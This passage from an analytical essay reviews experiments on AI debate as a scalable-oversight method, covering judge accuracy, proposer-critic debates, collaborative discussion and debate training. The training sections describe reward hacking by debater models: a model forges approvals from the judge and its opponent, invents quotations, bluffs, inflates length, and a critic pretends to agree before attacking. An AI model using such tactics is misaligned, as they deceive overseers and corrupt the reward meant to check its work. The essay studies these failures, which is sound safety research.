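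But this experiment can't show whether such exchanges changed anyone's mind. Participants answered only before the debate and after all three rounds, so nobody knows how many had changed their minds after the openings. Comparing debate with consultancy can't separate the effect of the opening arguments from that of the exchange either, because consultancy removes the entire opposing case. Asking participants again after each round would help separate the two.

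The 41.3% and 57.6% also come from a particular set of statements, which the researchers wrote themselves and didn't have experts verify. Each false statement followed from a false general belief, so a debater could sometimes correct both by establishing one basic fact, such as that Concorde had flown. A debater would have much more to address when replying to a physics argument with 30 connected claims, like those Barnes and Christiano wrote out.

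### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges could do better than one. In their analysis, they put people who had judged the same debate separately into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Voting added little, since individuals in a similar pool were right about 61% of the time after the debate.

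In another experiment, people discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. When people discussed the debate with two language models, one arguing for each statement, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The discussions gave judges another opportunity to raise and answer objections, but did not clearly improve their accuracy.

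### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to language models as well. Most of the models already knew many of the answers.

| Model judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
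| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Gemma, a small open model, ended up slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Both debate and consultancy misled Claude Sonnet 4, which fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues told each model to hold the right general belief in half of the trials and the wrong one in the other half, so that the models' starting beliefs would be more like those of the human participants. When the assigned belief was right, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% after debate. When it was wrong, Claude's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions asked the models both to stay in character and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that kept its wrong belief may have been staying in character without being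 persuaded by the dishonest debater.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. This fits the studies with hidden stories, where judges had to get nearly all their information from the debaters. It also makes these results from model judges a poor test of replies, because a model trained on text saying that Concorde flew can pick the right statement without checking whether anyone answered the objection.

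Panels of models did little better. Seven judges were no more accurate than three, and forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%. When three copies discussed the debate without having to agree, a judge in the minority was at least as likely to give up a correct answer (25.8% of the time) as to correct a wrong one (17.7%).

Mixed panels of seven improved after discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. These panels combined different models, and each judge also had a different persona, with attributes such as religion and political affiliation, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped.

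## Whether model judges check replies or only summarise them

Most of the model judges that Carro and colleagues tested could already answer many of the questions without the debate, so their verdicts are weak evidence of how they used it. A better test would use problems that the judge often gets wrong and let the judge see everything the debaters can see. A critic would then have no hidden passage to quote, and could help only by pointing out something that the judge could check but might have missed.

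Early results from such tests were mixed. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant was randomly assigned to defend the right answer or a wrong one. But when the judge could see all the material, debate sometimes did worse than having the judge answer unaided.

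### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate does help such a judge. In their proposer-critic debates, a weaker judge ruled on whether the proposer's answer was correct. They used 976 programming problems with hidden tests for correctness, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one.

The judges were scored by macro-F1, the measure used in the CLARITY competition, because most of the answers were correct. The largest Qwen model, for example, solved about 74% of the programming problems, so a judge that accepted all of that model's programs would be right 74% of the time without checking anything. Its F1 would be 0.85 for correct programs but 0 for incorrect ones, because it never rejects a program. Its macro-F1, the average of the two, would be 0.42.

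| Debaters / judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Wrong verdicts, consultancy | Wrong verdicts, debate | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 19.5% | 12.1% | +0.140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 8.3% | +0.140 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 30.3% | 19.3% | +0.157 |
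| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 18.1% | 16.9% | +0.014 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 23.6% | 22.4% | −0.002 |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges. The changes for the last two could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with gains of up to about 0.03 for gpt-oss and 0.05 for the small Qwen judge.

For the three judges that improved, debate mainly reduced how often they accepted a wrong answer, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected correct answers about as often as before. The reduction would matter in training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for producing it.

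About half of the first pair's gain from debate came from the judge's instructions to be sceptical and to test the program itself, which led it to reject correct programs when there was no critic. Simpler instructions raised macro-F1 from 0.692 to 0.774 under consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 under debate, reducing the gain from debate to 0.073.

### What checking looks like

In one programming problem, the program must build a tree (a branching structure of nodes) with $n$ nodes whose sizes add up to $s$, or report that none exists. A node's size is the number of nodes below it, plus one for the node itself. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, when all the other nodes hang directly from the top one, but the proposer's program ruled out only totals below $n$.

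Without a critic, the judge ran the three examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, found no errors and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge rederived it, then tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, which neither debater had used. The smallest total for three nodes is 5, so the program should have reported that no such tree exists. It built one instead, and the judge rejected the program.

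A judge that only summarises would have noted that the critic disputed the lower limit and the proposer defended it, and then picked a side. To find out how often each judge did its own checking, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' explanations. These are the shares of correct verdicts in which the judge did some verification of its own:

| Judge | Saw the answer alone | Consultancy | Saw the answer and the critic's opening | Full debate |
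|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing from debate checked less when there was a critic. For gpt-oss, the rate of checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. It usually repeated the debaters' claims.

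The critics may have contributed to this. In the one full gpt-oss transcript that Elasky and colleagues publish, the critic's opening is the single word "DISAGREE", which gives the judge nothing specific to check. But the critics can't be the whole explanation, because the same judge checked the program far more often without a critic.

No human checked Claude Opus's labels, so the exact rates are uncertain. In one of the five pairs, Claude Opus was also assessing a judge from its own family. But a systematic labelling error could produce a fall from 82% to 31% only if the error depended on whether a critic was present.

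### Two conditions for a gain

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the judge checks the critic's claims and the critic is better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer.

The first condition is stricter than it may sound. In all five pairs, the debater model was better at assessing answers than at producing them. But the critic's macro-F1 was slightly below the judge's for gpt-oss, and only 0.007 above it for the small Qwen pair. Those two judges could have gained almost nothing from their critics, even by checking every claim.

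A test with a larger judge supports this explanation. When Elasky and colleagues gave the first pair's debates to a judge as large as the debaters, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 under consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 under debate. The critic had already brought the smaller judge up to about the larger one's level.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker because both conditions failed in the same two pairs. Separating them would require a judge that checks replies but has a poor critic, or one that has a good critic but doesn't check replies.

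A judge might do well by copying a good critic. In the three successful pairs, the critics misjudged 10.7%, 9.1% and 21.9% of the answers, and judges who saw only the critic's opening misjudged 11.3%, 9.2% and 20.0%. These judges would have had nearly the same error rates if they had just repeated the critic's verdict, so the evidence that they did more comes from the labels Claude Opus gave their explanations.

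### Removing the replies

After the critic's opening, both sides spoke in two further rounds. Elasky and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with and without these later speeches. For the three pairs where debate helped, removing the later speeches left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged.

| Debaters / judge | Debates in which the critic disagreed | Verdicts that changed | Wrong without the speeches | Wrong with them |
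|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 22.7% | 36 of 976 | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 1 of 120 | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 21.0% | 7 of 119 | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 18.1% | 63 of 982 | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 32.6% | 132 of 988 | 22.6% | 22.4% |

The speeches changed the smallest judge's verdicts the most, but its overall error rate stayed almost the same. Of the 132 verdicts they changed, 104 went from rejecting the answer to accepting it, and the judge accepted more wrong answers as well as more correct ones.

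The 94–99% figure may understate how much replies matter, because in most of these debates the critic agreed with the proposer and there was no objection to answer. In the first pair, the critic objected in about 222 debates. If all 36 changed verdicts came from those debates, the speeches changed about 16% of their verdicts. The true share is probably lower, since some of the changes came from debates in which both sides agreed.

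A reply could also rescue a correct answer only if the critic had wrongly attacked it, which happened in 3.5% of the first pair's debates, 0.8% of the second's and 1.7% of the third's. Even perfect rebuttals could therefore have lowered the error rates only slightly.

Replies had far more opportunity to do harm. The critics in these three pairs rightly objected to between 19% and 29% of all answers, and each time the proposer could try to persuade the judge to accept the answer anyway. The proposers rarely succeeded, as the case for debate requires. In the first pair, the speeches led the judge to accept about eight more of the 187 wrong programs to which the critic had rightly objected. But nobody had trained these proposers to escape an objection, and training may change what they do.

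### Why the replies made so little difference

The simplest explanation is that the critic's opening had settled the matter. Once a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can work through the program on that input, and further argument adds nothing. Elasky and colleagues favour this explanation. It fits the tree example, and it probably fits programming and puzzles better than most subjects, because there a single counterexample can be decisive and easy to check.

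Alternatively, the replies may have contained useful information that the judge couldn't use. The standard instructions warned the judge that a proposer defending its own code was likely to be biased, which could have led it to discount good rebuttals. But under simpler instructions that omitted this warning, the first pair's macro-F1 was 0.847 both with and without the speeches. The larger judge didn't benefit from the speeches under either set of instructions. These results make it less likely that a weak or overly suspicious judge was the problem, at least for that pair.

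The replies may also have been poor. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program but forgot a step that reduces a counter, so it wrongly concluded that the program would fail. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace. In a puzzle debate, a critic misread a 6 as a 7 in the proposer's grid and stuck to its claim after the proposer quoted the row. The rules encouraged this kind of restatement because neither side could change its position, which meant a critic that realised its mistake could not withdraw the objection.

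In the full gpt-oss transcript, the judge reached the wrong verdict even though the proposer gave a good reply. The task is to find the fewest grid points one must block to separate the points within distance $n$ of the centre from those farther away. The proposer's program rounds $n$ up to a power of two and multiplies the result by 4. The critic claimed that it multiplied $n$ itself by 4 and so printed 12 for $n=3$ instead of the correct 16. The proposer replied, correctly, that the program rounds 3 up to 4 and prints 16. The critic repeated its claim and added that the program also failed for $n=0$.

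The judge compared the critic's description with the code, found the description wrong and accepted the program. But the program does fail the hidden tests. For $n=4$ it prints 16 instead of 20. The judge was right that the proposer had answered the objection truthfully, but nobody had pointed out the program's actual error.

(Elasky and colleagues present this as a judge ignoring a correct counterexample, $n=0$. The code that the judge saw handles $n=0$ correctly.)

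The judge's own testing didn't help, because the judge checked that the answer followed the proposer's formula without checking whether the formula fitted the puzzle. For $n=10$, it gave 64 as the expected output, which is what the formula predicts, but the right answer is 56. Elasky and colleagues call this mistake "frame inheritance", and it was present in at least 89% of the cases in which judges accepted a wrong puzzle answer.

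Elasky and colleagues suggest stopping after one critique when labelling answers as correct or incorrect. Further speeches made each debate two to four times as expensive. They do not extend this suggestion to training, where rebuttal turns may have other effects.

### Letting the experts change their minds

If replies achieve little because neither side may concede, one remedy is to allow concessions. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared ordinary debate with a format in which two expert models try to reach agreement. In each round, both models look for the point that their disagreement depends on, then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker model gives the verdict.

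Jiang and colleagues took difficult multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks and used only the 620 cases where the two experts gave different answers and one was right. They tested two pairs of experts (GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking) and two judges (GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B).

| How the judge reached its verdict | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without help | 19.6% |
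| After debate | 49.2% |
| After reading separate arguments from the two experts | 57.0% |
| After collaborative discussion | 62.1% |
| For comparison: the stronger expert alone | 64.6% |

Exactly one of the two answers was right, so random guessing would have averaged 50%. Judges did no better than that with debate, and they did better when the experts argued separately, without replying to each other.

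Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and benchmark, but the judge contributed little beyond passing on the experts' conclusions. In the cases that Jiang and colleagues counted, the experts agreed 607 times, and the judge adopted their answer 605 times.

The discussion moved the experts towards the right answer more often than away from it. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller sample where each expert had started with the right answer about half the time. Accuracy across the 12 combinations averaged about 59% with collaboration and 42% with debate. A reply that doesn't help a weak judge may still help an opponent who understands it and is free to concede.

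But a concession isn't good evidence that the objection was sound. Jiang and colleagues report shares for each kind of move, which are enough to work out how often each model switched to the other's answer.

| Model | Switched when its own answer was right | Switched when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

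GPT-4o conceded almost equally often whether it was right or wrong, so a judge could learn almost nothing from its concessions. Kimi's concessions were more informative. This difference may help explain why collaboration improved on debate by 21 points for the pair with Kimi but only 4 points for the pair with GPT-4o.

Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases where both experts settle on the wrong answer. A judge that accepts every agreement can't correct the error. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest benchmark, the verdicts for GPT-4o and Claude were right less than 40% of the time, although Claude alone had been right 63.6%.

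The method also assumes that both experts are honestly looking for the answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest expert would undermine both this method and debate. The harm could be greater in collaboration, because a dishonest model that never conceded would nearly always win agreement from a partner as pliable as GPT-4o, and the judge would see no remaining dispute. In a debate, the judge still sees the honest side's objection, and stronger judges seem able to use it. When Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different ability, collaboration was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest group, but debate was about 3 points better for the others.

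### When wording changes the verdict

A judge who doesn't check an argument may respond to how it sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using debates about four detective stories. Language models wrote the debates, with one side accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. The final verdicts came from 369 human judges, who each read one debate.

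Liu and colleagues planned the content of each turn separately from its style. The content plan set out the evidence and the point of every sentence, so they could rewrite one side's arguments while keeping the evidence the same. In the jargon version, for example, a witness's mistake about the time might become "a localized temporal inconsistency". Other versions used logical fallacies, kept returning to an early point so that the judge would measure later ones against it (anchoring), or made the argument longer.

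| Change to one side's speeches | Shift in verdicts towards that side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Greater length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined effect was statistically significant, and it isn't purely an effect of style. The longer speeches contained an extra reason, the anchoring versions rearranged the argument, and a fallacy changes the reasoning as well as the words. Jargon comes closest to changing only the wording, and its effect could be zero.

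Liu and colleagues used six models to help choose the debates. Each model judged every altered version, and a version was kept only if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the altered side and none away from it. The researchers rewrote the rest until they passed. This selection guaranteed that every altered debate in the study had swayed at least one model, so that doesn't show how often jargon or length sways a model. The 8.6-point estimate also comes from these selected debates, and the average piece of jargon may have less effect.

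The side that spoke first also seemed to have an advantage. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the same side always spoke first in a given story, so the difference may be because the two stories where the honest side spoke first were easier.

When asked after their verdict, 88 people correctly said which side's speeches showed a bias. Of these, 48% had favoured that side, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been more inclined to call it biased.

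Liu and colleagues write that presentation can influence judges even when the other side has a chance to respond. Their experiment doesn't really test this, because they altered one side's speeches but left the opponent's as they were in the original debate. If the altered speech misrepresented the opponent's argument, for instance, the opponent's rebuttal still answered the earlier, fairer version and never mentioned the distortion. To test whether a reply can undo such tactics, researchers would need the opponent to write it after reading the altered speech.

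## What training does to objections and replies

Nearly all the debaters so far were people or models not trained to win debates. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and training changes what models say. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. Here the reward is the judge's verdict. If Alice is defending a wrong answer, and evading an objection wins 30% of the time while conceding never wins, she will learn to evade. This is judge hacking, or winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors.

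Replies could therefore matter more in training than in a single debate. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the speeches after the critic's opening changed few verdicts, but they didn't study how those speeches would affect training.

### Training against a fixed judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was usually assessing a model that was better at mathematics.

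One model played both Alice and Bob. Kenton and colleagues ran format A, in which the judge saw only Alice's solution, as well as AB, which adds Bob's critique, and ABA, which also adds Alice's rebuttal. Alice's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that she won, and Bob's was the remaining share. In ABA, Alice's solution and rebuttal received the same reward.

Kenton and colleagues kept the true answers out of these rewards and used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained Alice directly on the true answers.

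| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes on the solution alone (A) | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes after a critique (AB) | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Bob's critiques closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that AB had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

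They consider it more important that accuracy in AB stayed near its peak as training continued. In format A, accuracy fell while Alice's reward kept rising. A developer without the true answers would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop training.

To measure how well the verdicts matched the truth, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If the judge accepts $a$ correct solutions and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ correct solutions and $d$ wrong ones, the coefficient is

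$$\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if verdicts are no better than chance, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Suppose Alice solves 70 problems out of 100 and then learns to persuade the judge without getting any better at mathematics:

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
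| After | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

In the actual experiment, the coefficient fell steadily in format A but stayed stable for much longer in AB.

Bob may not account for all of this difference. To keep debate training stable, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch of training examples was used to improve Alice's solutions. Slower learning could also delay judge hacking. Running format A with the same slower settings would help separate the two explanations.

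### What Alice learned without an opponent

In format A, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who was absent from that format. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One published example is a problem about a secretary's pile of letters. During the day, the boss puts nine numbered letters on the pile in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon.

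Alice answered 128 because she assumed that letter 9 was always the next to be typed. The right answer is 704, since the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may bring it later in the afternoon. After her solution, Alice added a passage in which "Bob" approves each step and the "judge" also approves, and the real judge accepted her answer.

Alice had forged her opponent's concession. No critic was there to object, but a real Bob can say that he never agreed. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice didn't develop these habits in AB, although she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

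### What Bob learned

Bob's reward gives him no reason to agree with Alice, even when she is right. If he confirms her solution and she gets all eight of the judge's votes, he earns nothing. If he invents a fault and wins one of those votes, he earns 0.125.

By default, Kenton and colleagues instructed Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. In another version, they instructed him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and both sets of instructions led to the same behaviour.

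Some of Bob's objections were good. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. Bob pointed out, in fewer than 100 words, that no such numbers could produce the value she gave. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected her answer.

He also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. This sometimes won him a few votes but rarely a majority. In another transcript, he accused Alice of contradicting herself about a special case that she had handled correctly. The judge checked her solution and accepted it.

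The judge rules only on Alice's final answer, which may be right even if one of her steps is wrong. So even after a sound objection, the judge may have to solve the problem itself. In the 2018 game, exposing one bad step would have been enough to win.

To find out whether Bob could do better, Kenton and colleagues stopped training Alice and rewarded Bob using the true answers. He learned reasonably well when he only had to say whether her solution was correct, but improved slowly when he had to convince the judge of the right verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear reward or too hard to persuade.

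A theoretical paper, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), finds that even limited noise in the judge's feedback can disproportionately reduce the accuracy of what debaters learn. It also finds that competition between debaters can work less well than cooperation.

### When a rebuttal turn helped

In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, ABA was no better than AB. Kenton and colleagues think Bob's critique already kept the judge's verdicts reliable, leaving little for a rebuttal to improve.

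They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to under 50 words. With this judge, verdicts stayed most reliable in ABA, then AB, then A, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Her accuracy in ABA with the weakened judge nearly matched her accuracy in AB with the standard judge.

But the debates were poor. In AB, Bob mostly bluffed. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals. His valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes. Adding a rebuttal didn't improve his behaviour, and Alice responded with bold type, capitals and accusations of her own.

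Bad rebuttals can still improve the reward if they help correct solutions more than wrong ones. Suppose that after Bob's bluffs, the weakened judge accepts 45% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. If adding Alice's rebuttals raises these figures to 80% and 40%, her advantage from being right grows from 15 percentage points to 40. She has more reason to solve the problem, even though the judge accepts more wrong solutions.

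A simple reply could defeat an objection that rests on an invented quotation. If Bob attributes a sentence to Alice, she can say that she never wrote it, and the judge can check. A loud denial might work as well as a polite one. In ABA, the judge also seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics, perhaps because it went back to the solution after reading two conflicting accounts.

The one ABA transcript that Kenton and colleagues publish doesn't settle the matter. Alice correctly solved a problem in which $y=\tfrac34x$ and $x^y=y^x$. Bob named no error and only asked the judge to look carefully at her analysis of where $\ln t/t$ rises and falls. One version of his instructions told him to do something similar when he couldn't find a mistake.

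Alice replied that Bob had misrepresented her, repeated her formula for the function's slope and called his critique baseless. She could have answered better by pointing out that her solution didn't depend on this analysis, because she had found $x$ by substituting one equation into the other. The judge briefly explained that her calculation was correct and that Bob's critique didn't challenge it, but didn't mention the rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues say the rebuttal enabled the right verdict, but the judge might have reached it anyway.

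Kenton and colleagues measured reward, accuracy and agreement with the truth. Their accounts of bluffing and shouting come from a partly automated reading of transcripts, and they don't report how often either happened. We therefore know that the extra turn helped the weakened judge, but not whether it helped because Alice answered Bob's objections. One way to find out would be to replace her rebuttal with a fixed sentence, such as "Please check Bob's claims against my solution."

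Another experiment shows that Alice can improve despite bad objections. Kenton and colleagues told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge, which for Alice meant giving wrong answers. Training soon taught her to ignore this instruction and solve the problems. Bob kept objecting to arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge kept believing him. The judge's verdicts got worse, yet Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debates. She could still improve as long as correct answers won more often than wrong ones.

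### Word limits and what they cost

When critiques had no length limit, Bob's became much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the debaters.

Critiques and rebuttals were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with every extra word. Alice's solutions had no limit. The limits kept Bob from winning through length alone, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Alice's accuracy stayed stable even then.

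The limits could also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error clearly enough for the judge to understand. Kenton and colleagues didn't measure this effect. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits, so any loss of accuracy from cutting the limit from 150 words to 50 was small for these problems. It might be larger for a physics argument with 30 connected claims.

A word limit may also hurt honest debaters more than dishonest ones, because a debater can invent a quotation in one sentence but may need a page to explain why a proof fails. Barnes and colleagues used an even tighter limit of 250 characters, or about 40 words, but debaters could explain a disputed claim further in later rounds, whereas Bob has to explain everything in one turn in AB.

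### How other set-ups compare

Three other experiments also gave debaters a reason to win, in different ways. The oldest is *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. In the second, a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, another team trained debaters on mathematics problems. In the third, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by choosing among many speeches from an unchanged model.

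| Experiment | Task | How debaters became better at winning | Judge | Who spoke last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Mathematics | Reinforcement learning | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Critic in AB, proposer in ABA |
| Concurrent experiment | Easier mathematics | Reinforcement learning | Llama 3.1 8B | Critic |
| Arcadia Alignment | Programs, grid puzzles and formal proofs | Selection among samples | Qwen3.6-35B, answering in one word | Critic, or proposer if there was a rebuttal |
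| *Training Language Models to Win Debates* | Stories hidden from the judge | Training on pairs of speeches, favouring the more persuasive | GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts | Both at once |

In the experiment with hidden stories, each debater defended an assigned answer. Training rewarded each speech by how confident the judge would be in that debater's side at the end. After training, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement.

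Hearing both sides probably contributed more to debate's advantage over consultancy than hearing them reply to each other. In one comparison, the judge read arguments for both answers from consultants who hadn't seen each other's speeches, and this closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy.

In the sample transcript from fully trained debaters, both replies begin by accusing the other side of misinterpreting a character's words. One side says a family is travelling to colonise planets, and the other says it is travelling to make money. The accusation could be made about almost any quotation, so the judge has to check it against the passage.

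#### A critic who agrees, then attacks

The results were less encouraging in the concurrent mathematics experiment, where the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn nearly every solution in harsh language and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

In the longer format, the critic spoke, the proposer replied, and the critic spoke again. The critic learned to say in its first speech that the solution seemed correct and then to attack it in its final speech. The proposer's rebuttal turn was useless because it came before the attack.

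Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the other team had to limit its model's reasoning because the model could already solve most of the problems, while their own problems were harder and their models more capable. But the results are more alike than this suggests, since Kenton and colleagues' critic also dominated until they limited the length of its critiques. In both experiments, Alice could improve even while Bob's objections were bad.

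#### Choosing the most persuasive speech

Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The main test used 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong. The team then calculated what would happen if each debater drew several of these texts at random and used the one the judge favoured most.

If the judge ranks $N$ solutions from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), and the proposer draws $n$ of them with replacement, the chance of using the one ranked $k$ is

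$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being used after one draw and an 18% chance after ten. Increasing the number of draws, $n$, therefore gives the judge's preferences more influence, much as further training would. The team could increase $n$ separately for solutions, critiques and rebuttals.

Without a critic, choosing solutions by the judge's preferences made them less accurate on programming questions, even though the judge accepted more of them. Adding a critic largely prevented this. Adding a rebuttal further improved the accuracy of the chosen solutions on programs and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs, where the rebuttal also made the judge accept more of the proposer's answers. The rebuttals seem to have persuaded the judge that some faulty proofs were sound.

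Choosing better critiques and rebuttals made no clear difference. An ordinary critic worked about as well as one chosen for how well it persuaded the judge. This appears to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that debate with an untrained critic was no better than format A. They concluded that Bob, the critic, had to be trained alongside Alice.

The difference may lie in what the proposer could learn. Arcadia's method chooses speeches separately for each question, so it can't discover a trick that works on all of them, as training can. Kenton and colleagues found that what Alice learned from the judge's votes carried over to new problems more fully than what she learned from the true answers, perhaps because the judge makes similar mistakes on every problem. Once Alice had mastered a general trick, an untrained critic might fail to expose it. But Arcadia also had too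 few samples to detect a small benefit from better critiques.

According to a follow-up comment on Arcadia's post, in every setting except programming with rebuttals, extra critiques helped much more when the judge's scores were averaged over them than when the critic used only the most damaging one. Averaging may help because one bad critique then has less influence on the reward.

The most persuasive critiques did help on some programming questions by giving an input on which the program failed. One program was supposed to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree. For a tree with a centre and two neighbours, it gave 6. A weaker critique also gave 6, so it found no error there, and the judge leaned towards accepting the program. A stronger one gave 4 as the right answer, and the judge rejected the program.

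Arcadia presents this as a successful counterexample. The program is wrong, but so is the critic's figure. The right answer is 5, because the first step reaches one neighbour, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other neighbour takes three more steps on average. The proposer could truthfully have replied that the critic's figure was wrong, and the judge would then have had to notice that the program's figure was wrong too.
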